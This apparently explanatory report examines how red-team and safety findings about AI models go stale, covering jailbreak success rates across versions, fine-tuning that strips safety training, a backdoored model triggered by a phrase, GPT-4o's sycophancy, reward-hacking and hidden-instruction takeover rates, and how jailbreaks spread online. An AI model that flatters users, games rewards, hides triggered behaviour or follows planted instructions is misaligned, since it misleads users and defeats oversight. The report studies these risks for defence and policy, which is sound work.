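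Findings about capability usually stay valid for longer than findings about safeguards. If testers show that a model without safeguards can plan a dangerous experiment, a new classifier makes that ability harder to reach but doesn't remove it. A finding that a particular attack gets past the classifier may be out of date after the classifier's next update. Early access therefore suits tests of what the model can do, while tests of the product's safeguards are better done late. The main exception is an early finding that the model lacks an ability, because later training may add it.

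Developers can reduce the trade-off by releasing a model in stages. The European Commission's Code lists this among its examples of safeguards, with a developer first opening the model to vetted users and then widening access as monitoring results come in. The first users try nearly the real product while few people have access to it. This works only if the developer keeps the same version as access widens, or tests again after changing it.

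### Measured changes between versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known measurement of such changes. They could do this because OpenAI had kept both versions of each model available to developers.

One of their tests used 100 sensitive questions that a model should refuse. They asked each question plainly and then again inside a jailbreak then circulating online. The figures are the share of questions that each model version answered.

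| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

By June, a red team's report from March would have overstated the jailbreak's success against GPT-4 by a factor of two and a half, but it would still have been almost exactly right for GPT-3.5. The two models came from the same company and changed over the same three months, so the age of a finding is a poor guide to whether it still holds. GPT-3.5 also answered more of the plain questions in June than in March, though a difference of six questions in 100 may be due to chance.

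The study found that a newer version of a model can score worse than an older one. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The second drop was largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around the code, which the test counted as part of the program. This would have caused problems for a customer whose software ran the code directly, but it did not mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Such misleading results are common when versions are compared. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use the same prompting techniques on every model they compare, to repeat runs with varied wording, and to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer.

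Chen and colleagues could see that behaviour had changed, but not which part of the version had caused it. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) isolated one part, further training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on new examples, and many developers sell it to customers who want to adapt a model to their work. In the first test, which assumed a malicious user, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid most of its safety training and cost less than 20 cents.

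The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave clearly harmful answers to about 5% of 330 harmful requests before this training and roughly 30% after it. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the rate rose from under 1% to about 16%. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact numbers depend on its judgement. The loss of safety also varied with technical settings, such as how strongly each example changed the weights, so a customer could not predict it from the data alone. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the damage but did not remove it. These models are long out of date, and the percentages don't apply to current ones. But a company that adapts a model for, say, customer service still cannot assume that the developer's red-team results apply to the adapted version.

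In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AI. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of test questions, while the original model never did. The researchers chose those questions because they brought out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A team that retested only the model's coding after this update would have missed these answers. In a variant, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

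Developers now publish some comparisons themselves, such as the refusal rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. Those figures compare two separate models, and OpenAI chose the attacks and counted the refusals itself. They are less useful for judging whether a finding still holds after a developer changes a model but keeps its name.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

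OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The model had become too flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added another training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

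Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and safety tests for dangerous answers. It also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. Both sets of results were good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, though its researchers were already working on related problems.

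OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new version before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were uneasy about its changed tone, but nobody named flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to good results from many users than to a few experts' vague unease, and it has since called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. The new reward had trained the model to give answers that people liked, and the trial measured the same thing, so it added little assurance however many users took part. The experts were the only independent check, but they had no agreed way to turn an impression into a reason to stop.

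OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in two steps. On Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Test results from that Saturday would no longer have described the product on Monday, and by Wednesday the product had changed again.

The episode shows how an update can add a flaw that no existing test is built to detect, though it was not strictly a failure of red teaming, because OpenAI's testers were not playing attackers. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numbers look good.

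### Rerunning old attacks on every version

The easiest way to keep findings up to date is to turn them into automated tests. The developer stores the testers' prompts and writes down the behaviour it wants, and a program checks each new version's answers against that description. Ahmad and colleagues describe how this worked for DALL-E 3, where a language model passes users' requests on to the image generator. OpenAI took the testers' prompts, along with many variants written by GPT-4, and used a classifier to check that the language model either refused a forbidden request or rewrote it enough to be acceptable. Testers can also identify new subjects to measure. After they found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, OpenAI built further tests of whether one model could hide a message that another could read.

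A rerun suite is best at catching flaws that come back. If someone shortens the standing instructions and an old jailbreak starts working again, the suite can detect this within hours, without taking any expert's time. OpenAI's regression tests for Astra serve this purpose.

But running each attack once is not enough to show that a flaw has been fixed. Suppose a jailbreak used to succeed one time in twenty. A single rerun will fail 95% of the time even if nothing has changed, and the developer may record the flaw as fixed. The developer would have to run the attack 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A suite that runs every stored attack once will mostly detect reliable jailbreaks that have returned.

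More fundamentally, the suite misses new flaws because it contains only attacks that someone has already thought of. In April 2025, no stored prompt could have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had no release test for it. The tests it promised afterwards should catch the same fault if it returns, but probably not the next unexpected change in the model's character.

A stored attack also loses value once developers train on it. A model that has learned to refuse a set of known prompts will pass a test that uses them, even though reworded versions may still work. The test then measures how well the fix works on the old prompts. Developers can counter this by keeping some attacks out of training and having people write new variants for each version of the model, but that brings back some of the work that automation was meant to save.

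Automated grading also has limits. The formatting marks in the 2023 study made a program look broken when it wasn't, and a grader tuned to how one version refuses may misclassify the next version's refusals. Ahmad and colleagues also note that some policies don't show up in a single exchange, because the company enforces them through monitoring or by acting against a user's account. A suite of single prompts cannot test those policies. The company's policies also change, so an answer that was a violation last year may be acceptable now, and someone has to update the expected answers as well as the attacks.

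### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

Rerunning old tests can't replace a fresh search, so somebody has to decide when a change is big enough to need one. The European Commission's Code of Practice has the most explicit published rules on this. The Code is voluntary, as the research centre CSET points out, and was written to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's duties on 2 August 2026, by demanding information or access to models or by recalling a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

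The Code has two levels of testing. Lighter tests, which may be automated, take place throughout a model's life at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. It can define them by time, computing power used in training, stage of development, number of users, computing power per answer, or new tools and permissions. A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. After that, the developer has to repeat it, as far as earlier work no longer applies, and update its report to the EU's AI Office whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

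- A condition has come about that the developer itself had named in its report as one under which its case would no longer hold.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or permissions have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- The way people use the model, or the systems it is built into, has changed materially or will do so.
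- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the full assessment before it releases the change. In the other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months.

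The first of the five grounds is the most useful for red teaming, because it requires developers to say in advance what would make their conclusions out of date. A red team could do the same for every result, for instance by writing that a finding holds only with the current classifier and without web access. Readers would then know when to stop relying on the finding, which they can't learn from a success rate alone.

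The weak point is the word "materially", because each developer decides for itself whether a change is material, and will often base that decision on the lighter tests. If those tests mostly repeat old attacks, they will miss the kind of new flaw that a full assessment is supposed to find, and the developer won't order one. The GPT-4o update is an example, though it came eleven weeks before the Code. Further training had changed the model's tendencies, which is one of the Code's examples, but OpenAI's numbers looked good, so the company would probably have judged the change immaterial. The update's flaw, flattery, might not have counted anyway, since the Code deals with large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the manipulation of whole populations.

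The six-month rule is a backstop with three exceptions. A developer may skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and permissions haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The first exception does not require safeguards to stay the same, although the general rule could still require an update if a classifier is weakened. The second reasonably limits the developer's workload, but the older model may stay in use long after its successor appears.

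To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. This spares developers from repeating expensive work on a smaller and weaker model. But low benchmark scores are evidence about the new model's abilities, not about whether its refusals hold up as well. The other conditions cover refusals only as far as the developer already knows of a difference. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full process, if the developer knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

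### Company triggers

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could replace the Code's open-ended trigger points with exact ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it for an imaginary company and does not present it as good enough to make the risks acceptable. In the draft, the company runs lighter tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) doubles, after every phase of later training, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, before it runs significant operations inside the company, and when benchmarks reveal new abilities. These triggers are harder to dispute than "materially", because a company either has or hasn't given the model a new tool. Several also match the parts of a version that change most often. However, the list does not include new classifiers or rewritten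 standing instructions, which would have to be covered by the general rule on material changes.

In practice, companies have used looser rules. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for an assessment of every new frontier model before release. An existing model needed a new assessment if OpenAI significantly changed how it offered the model, such as by letting customers fine-tune it, and the earlier report no longer reasonably applied as a result. Smaller updates needed one only if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. That edition appeared ten days before the GPT-4o update, but a trigger based on capability would not have required a new assessment for a change in the model's manner.

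Anthropic began in 2023 with a fixed interval of three months between evaluations. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This was reasonable, since hurried testers may fail to bring out what a model can do, and the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for eliciting capabilities. But a model can change several times in six months, as OpenAI's five updates in a year show. A fixed interval is useful only if changes can also trigger an evaluation. Anthropic's policy at the time had one such trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last full assessment. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that when a model needed stronger safeguards, the company also had to test the model's capabilities again to confirm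 that those safeguards were enough.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around Risk Reports, each of which covers all its deployed models. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), each report describes the models "at the time of publication", so Anthropic itself treats the findings as specific to that date. Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed how the company updates its account of a single model's risks between reports. Anthropic has also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February text, an outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar, and the report is heavily redacted. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the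 company has also been able to request such a review.

Version 3.1 also commits Anthropic to keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, though the company may change the details of these protections. This addresses the risk that an update will weaken a defence without anyone noticing. The commitment is hard to check, because robustness is always relative to some set of attacks. A new classifier may block everything that the first one blocked and still have a gap of its own, so a comparison on old attacks can show only that it is at least as robust against those attacks.

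The rules go out of date too. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases (their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Two years is a long time when models may change every ten weeks, though rules that refer to kinds of change should last longer than rules that refer to particular tests.

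New searches by people are still the best way to find what a rerun test suite misses, and the Code provides for them by requiring evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. After release, developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. By testing both versions, an outsider can tell whether a flaw is gone from the model or only hidden by a filter that the next update might change.

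## How new attacks and rival tools change the risk of an unchanged model

A red team's report may no longer describe a model's risk a year later, even if the developer has not changed the model, its classifiers or its instructions. Attackers learn, people outside the company build better tools around the model, more people use it, and rival products catch up with what it offers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the related criticism that cybersecurity tests measure what a model can do but leave out the conditions in which attackers work and the damage they could cause. Those conditions and the potential damage can change while the model stays the same.

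### Attackers, toolkits and users

Attackers can study a defence for as long as it stays in place. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past all of them, although most of the defences had blocked almost every attack when their developers tested them.

Tools made by others can let a model do more, even if its developer adds none. Anthropic has described an experiment on simulated networks that compared unaided models with models using Incalmo, a purpose-built attack toolkit. The researchers told the models only about the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, and the models then carried out the attacks on their own. The networks had no active defences, which made them easier to break into, and the models are now old. But Anthropic expects that better toolkits, like larger models and specialised training, could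 make such abilities grow quickly. If a red team tested a model without a toolkit and found it unable to carry out a long attack, that finding may no longer hold once a good toolkit is released.

As a model gains users, more people try to misuse it and somebody is more likely to find a jailbreak. Suppose each user has a one-in-ten-million chance (an invented figure) of finding a universal jailbreak within a year. The chance that at least one user finds one is then just under 10% with a million users and almost 100% with 100 million. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that people who would never misuse a model may still share a jailbreak with those who would.

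Wider use also helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its work on cyber risk that a capability that is advanced today may later become "commonplace defensive practice". Once defenders have used AI to find and repair flaws in their software, an attacker with the same model has fewer left to find.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that runs inside very many programs. Anthropic used Log4Shell in 2026 to show how capability gain depends on the date.

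In the example, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have done this in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. Today the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it. The same jailbreak, leading to the same answer, now gives an attacker nothing new because "the baseline moved". The capability gain is therefore zero, which makes the whole finding merely informational on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

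The Log4Shell example covers only one flaw. A model that could find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it could probably find other unknown flaws, which would still be very useful to an attacker. Before lowering the risk rating of an old finding, a developer has to check that the underlying ability has become common, not just that the one answer the testers recorded is now widely known.

An answer rated zero can still be harmful. The Frontier Model Forum published its own draft rating framework in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the example of attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell these attacks, so a jailbreak that gets a model to launch one adds little to what attackers can already do, but the attack still takes the website down. The article also warns that a zero given in 2026 probably won't mean the same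 as one given in 2028. These ratings need a date and a note of the tools the raters used for comparison.

A finding can therefore become more or less serious over time. A jailbreak that only one trusted researcher knows becomes much more serious if it leaks. A jailbreak that used to produce a useless plan also becomes much more serious if a new toolkit can carry out the plan. But an attacker may gain little from a jailbreak that once looked alarming if a flaw has been repaired, a better scanner is available or a rival tool is equally capable.

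When a rival model starts giving the same dangerous answers, a developer's finding about its own model becomes less serious, even though the public is no safer and may be worse off. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can go to the next. If Grok 4.5 gives the same dangerous answer after a search costing $58, a jailbreak of a better-defended model that yields only that answer adds almost nothing. The jailbreak may still add a lot if the better-defended model is also more capable. A company can reasonably use capability gain to decide which of its own flaws to fix first, but it is a poor measure of total danger, because every company could truthfully report a small gain over the others while all their models became more dangerous.

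Developers can also use the baseline to decide what a safeguard should block. Anthropic wants the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. When rivals improve, Anthropic has a reason to allow more. A red team's list of "violations" for such a classifier will therefore go out of date even if nobody retrains the model or the classifier.

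### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". If attackers or rival tools change, the environment is no longer the one the argument covers, and somebody has to check the argument again.

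The paper distinguishes two kinds of case a developer can make. In a case based on inability, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In a case based on safeguards, the developer argues that people can't get at the help. Better toolkits threaten the first, and new jailbreaks threaten the second.

Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind, in which a hypothetical developer's model could give real help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if they work on it for more than two weeks.

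The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and any wording. A judge scores each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given amount of time.

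The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system only tells testers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long attackers would need after release.

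This gives the developer a number of hours or days, but no way yet to tell whether that is enough to put attackers off. For this the developer needs a model of the attackers, with seven inputs:

| Input | Symbol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts per year | a | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt | D | Expert judgement |
| Distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend | f(t) | Expert judgement |
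| Chance of success after time t without the AI model | p_none(t) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success after time t with the model and no safeguards | p_pre(t) | Experts, using capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Q | Experts, using capability tests |
| Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | E(r) | Red team |

A novice with an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same novice needs E(r) days more to get equally far. Clymer and colleagues write this as

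p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_post is the chance of success with the protected model. The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R with p_post and again with p_none, and the difference is the risk the model adds. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for the second calculation, evidently by mistake.)

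### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each successful attempt causes $100 million of damage. A novice makes one request a day, and the red team found that getting a request past the safeguards takes two extra days. Work that takes one day with an unprotected model therefore takes three with the protected one, so a novice achieves as much in 90 days with safeguards as in 30 days without them.

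| Time the attacker spends | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model, no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% (as after 10 days without safeguards) |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 6% | 1% (as after 30 days) |
| 180 days | 10% | 2% | 15% | 3% (as after 60 days) |

Without the model, the average chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.35%. With ten attempts a year and $100 million in damage per success, the expected damage is $3.5 million a year. With the protected model, the average chance is 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.6%, and the expected damage is $6 million a year. The model therefore adds $2.5 million a year in expected damage. If the developer's limit is $10 million, it can release the model.

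Each change described at the start of this section alters a different input. In the next table, only one input changes at a time, and the model stays the same.

| What changes | Damage without the model | Damage with it | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as at release | $3.5m | $6m | $2.5m |
| A universal jailbreak removes the two-day delay | $3.5m | $39m | $35.5m |
| A new toolkit raises success with the unprotected model to 4% after 30 days and 8% after 60 | $3.5m | $20m | $16.5m |
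| Attempts rise from 10 to 50 a year | $17.5m | $30m | $12.5m |
| A rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards | $39m | $39m | $0 |

In three of the four cases the model now exceeds the limit, though the developer has changed nothing and the original test was sound. In the last case the added risk drops to zero because no attacker would bother to get past the model's safeguards, yet the expected damage is more than six times what it was at release. Developers should publish both figures, because a developer that published only the added risk would report its best result in the most dangerous year.

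### The weakest assumptions

Only one of the seven inputs comes from the red team. The others rest wholly or partly on expert judgement, and the result is just as sensitive to some of them. If the damage per success in the example were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the AI model would add $25 million a year in damage and fail the test, even if the testers had recorded their hours accurately. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that it is still generally more useful than no model.

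They also list six assumptions about attackers and admit that some are false. They respond that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The risk model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly and independent of one another. A developer can set the number high, but real attempts may come in waves, such as after a jailbreak spreads online or after news of a successful attack. The risk model also assumes that the AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. That leaves out people who try only because the AI makes the plan look feasible, and any help that makes a successful attack more destructive. The developer could account for these effects by raising the values for attempts or damage, but would have to guess by how much.

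Novices are also assumed to make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model, and to gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number per day. That daily limit may be reasonable for someone who spends most of the day on practical work. It is less reasonable for an attack carried out entirely on a computer, where an attacker with a reliable jailbreak could use as many answers as the model will give.

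The method's most limiting assumption is that an attack takes at least two weeks to succeed. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of case is hard to make if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. A fast attack might cause harm before the developer can respond to the first report. Developers who choose pessimistic values throughout would also sometimes hold back models that are safe enough.

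The developer's case has to assume that the model behaves in testing as it will in use, and this assumption can go out of date. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by judging that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement was about the models of 2025, so a developer using the argument now would need newer evidence.

### Updating the estimate after release

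The imagined developer follows three rules. It tests the model before release and does not deploy it if the estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps a red team working for as long as the model is in use, with permission to search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice attacker might. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

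Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate many deployments in which novices start their attempts at random times, then make all the safeguards fail at once. Novices need time to use the jailbreak, so with the example settings the yearly risk takes three months to rise above the limit, and a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

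However, the month begins when the developer notices the problem. If attackers shared a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the red team heard of it, the repair could come after about 14 weeks, which is too late in the paper's example. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts. More attempts would push the risk over the limit sooner, so three months is probably too long for a jailbreak that becomes widely known.

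Someone also has to update the written argument as the evidence changes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to do this after deployment as a subject for further research. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) proposes a partly automated system based on methods from self-driving cars. The developer ties claims in the safety case to measurable indicators, so that a change in an indicator shows which claims need rechecking. In the worked example, the claim that each request takes an attacker two extra days could be tied to how long the standing red team takes. The approach helps less with claims that nobody can measure regularly, such as those about the damage from an attack that has never happened.

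### Bounties, monitoring and public trackers

A developer needs new evidence to keep its risk estimate current. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) predicts that some protections will lose their effect over time and lists bug bounties and outside red teams among the ways to check them.

Standing bounties are good at bringing in new attacks. Anthropic, for example, has an open programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. But a month without reports may only mean that people have stopped looking or sold their findings elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, so some findings may never reach them.

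An ordinary bounty also records successful jailbreaks but not the hours other participants spent failing. Clymer and colleagues need those hours for their curves, so they suggest a bounty set up like their evaluation. They also suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. A falling price suggests that jailbreaks have become easier to find, even if no one has reported one.

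Monitoring shows what real attackers do, which no test can. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to study how attackers' sophistication and range of techniques relate to the danger they pose. Such data could improve guesses about how many people attempt attacks and how they go about it. But the data cover only the attackers Anthropic caught. The most skilled may have avoided detection, and a company can't see those who have moved to a rival or run an open model on their own computers. A fall in bans could therefore mean that there are fewer attackers or that they are hiding better.

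Public trackers can follow rival tools, which a single developer's own data can't. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks covering misuse, the strength of safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents. It developed 12 of them with the chipmaker Nvidia. The company uses contests among more than 23,000 red-teamers to find new attack techniques and turns these into tests, so the tracker could pick up new attacks sooner than a benchmark built once from published research.

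Models differ widely in how often hidden instructions in the material an agent reads can take them over. According to iAfrica, which relays a TechCrunch report, such instructions took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

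For an unchanged model, the most useful comparison would be between last year's attacks and this year's on the same version. Gray Swan's newly launched tracker can't provide this yet, and later editions will do so only if Gray Swan tests old models with new attacks. It would also have to keep running the old tests, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a worse score came from better attackers or a harder benchmark. Without new tests, the scores would become less informative about current attackers over time. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar limit because it is built from known attacks, and FAR.AI calls its accompanying standard for safeguards "a floor, not a ceiling".

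Gray Swan funds its own public tests, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells services to the companies it ranks. When it announced a $40 million funding round in May, Gray Swan (2026) advertised its place in 11 system cards from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, on Forbes' Bosnian site, also lists Google DeepMind and xAI as clients and notes that Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

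The first results don't suggest that the testing company is lenient towards its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, but xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Nvidia's model came last on hidden instructions, although Nvidia had helped to build most of the benchmarks. The testing company could still be lenient in less visible ways, such as in what it chooses to test, and the open licence on the results lets outsiders check only part of that.

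Readers of a tracker also need to know which version of a model each score belongs to. Gray Swan's launch announcement lists GPT-6 Astra among the models with the lowest rates of reward hacking, which start at 0.7%. The iAfrica report on the same tracker's launch ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, at 0.8%. A customer who uses one of these versions can't tell from the two accounts which score applies.

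## How publishing a jailbreak can increase misuse

A red team can increase the risk it is measuring if it posts a working jailbreak online, because people who would never have found the jailbreak can then copy it to misuse the model. But if the testers tell no one, the developer can't fix the flaw, and attackers may still find it on their own.

A jailbreak is an information hazard because publishing it can help people misuse the model. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues types of these hazards but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard is therefore a reason to think before publishing it, but does not by itself justify secrecy.

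### Technique, output and news

A red-team report can leak the jailbreak itself or harmful output from the model, such as working attack code. Even a report that gives no details can reveal that a model can do something dangerous.

| Leak | Who can use it | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Anyone with access to the model | Block it, if the developer runs the model on its own computers |
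| Harmful output | Anyone who can follow it, with or without the model | Almost nothing |
| News | Attackers deciding where to look | Strengthen safeguards before they arrive |

A harmful answer and the exact wording of a jailbreak are both what Bostrom calls data hazards, specific details that someone can use. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that may be enough for a well-prepared person to cause harm without such details. If testers black out a prompt and describe its approach in a sentence, a beginner can't copy the prompt, but an experienced attacker may be able to reconstruct it.

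Harmful output is usually the most dangerous part of a jailbreak report to leak. A jailbreak stops working once the developer blocks it, but instructions that someone has already copied remain just as useful. Output is also the easiest part to leave out. The developer needs the prompt to reproduce the flaw, and specialists need the output to check whether it is dangerous, but everyone else can learn how serious the flaw is from a rating.

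News that a jailbreak works is harder to contain than the jailbreak itself. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible, such as building a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. Developers deliberately publish this kind of news when they report dangerous capabilities in system cards, because customers and governments need to know about them.

Drawing attention to public information can make it more harmful. An attacker has many possible ways to cause damage and must search for the promising ones, so a list of the best saves them work. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A researcher who collects public jailbreaks and ranks them by success rate creates an attention hazard.

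Clumsy attempts to keep information secret also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that publicly threatens a researcher over a jailbreak likewise signals to others that the jailbreak is worth having.

### From publication to repair

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced how jailbreaks spread during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The models from that period are long out of date, but the study is still a useful history of what happens to a jailbreak after somebody posts it.

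Most people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active worked on 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Some jailbreaks were copied much more than others. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these circulated for 42 days on average, usually through two accounts. The 11 larger families circulated for 208 days on average and passed through 24 accounts on seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied the jailbreaks that worked. This is plausible, but the figures alone don't prove it, because a family that survives longer also has more time to grow.

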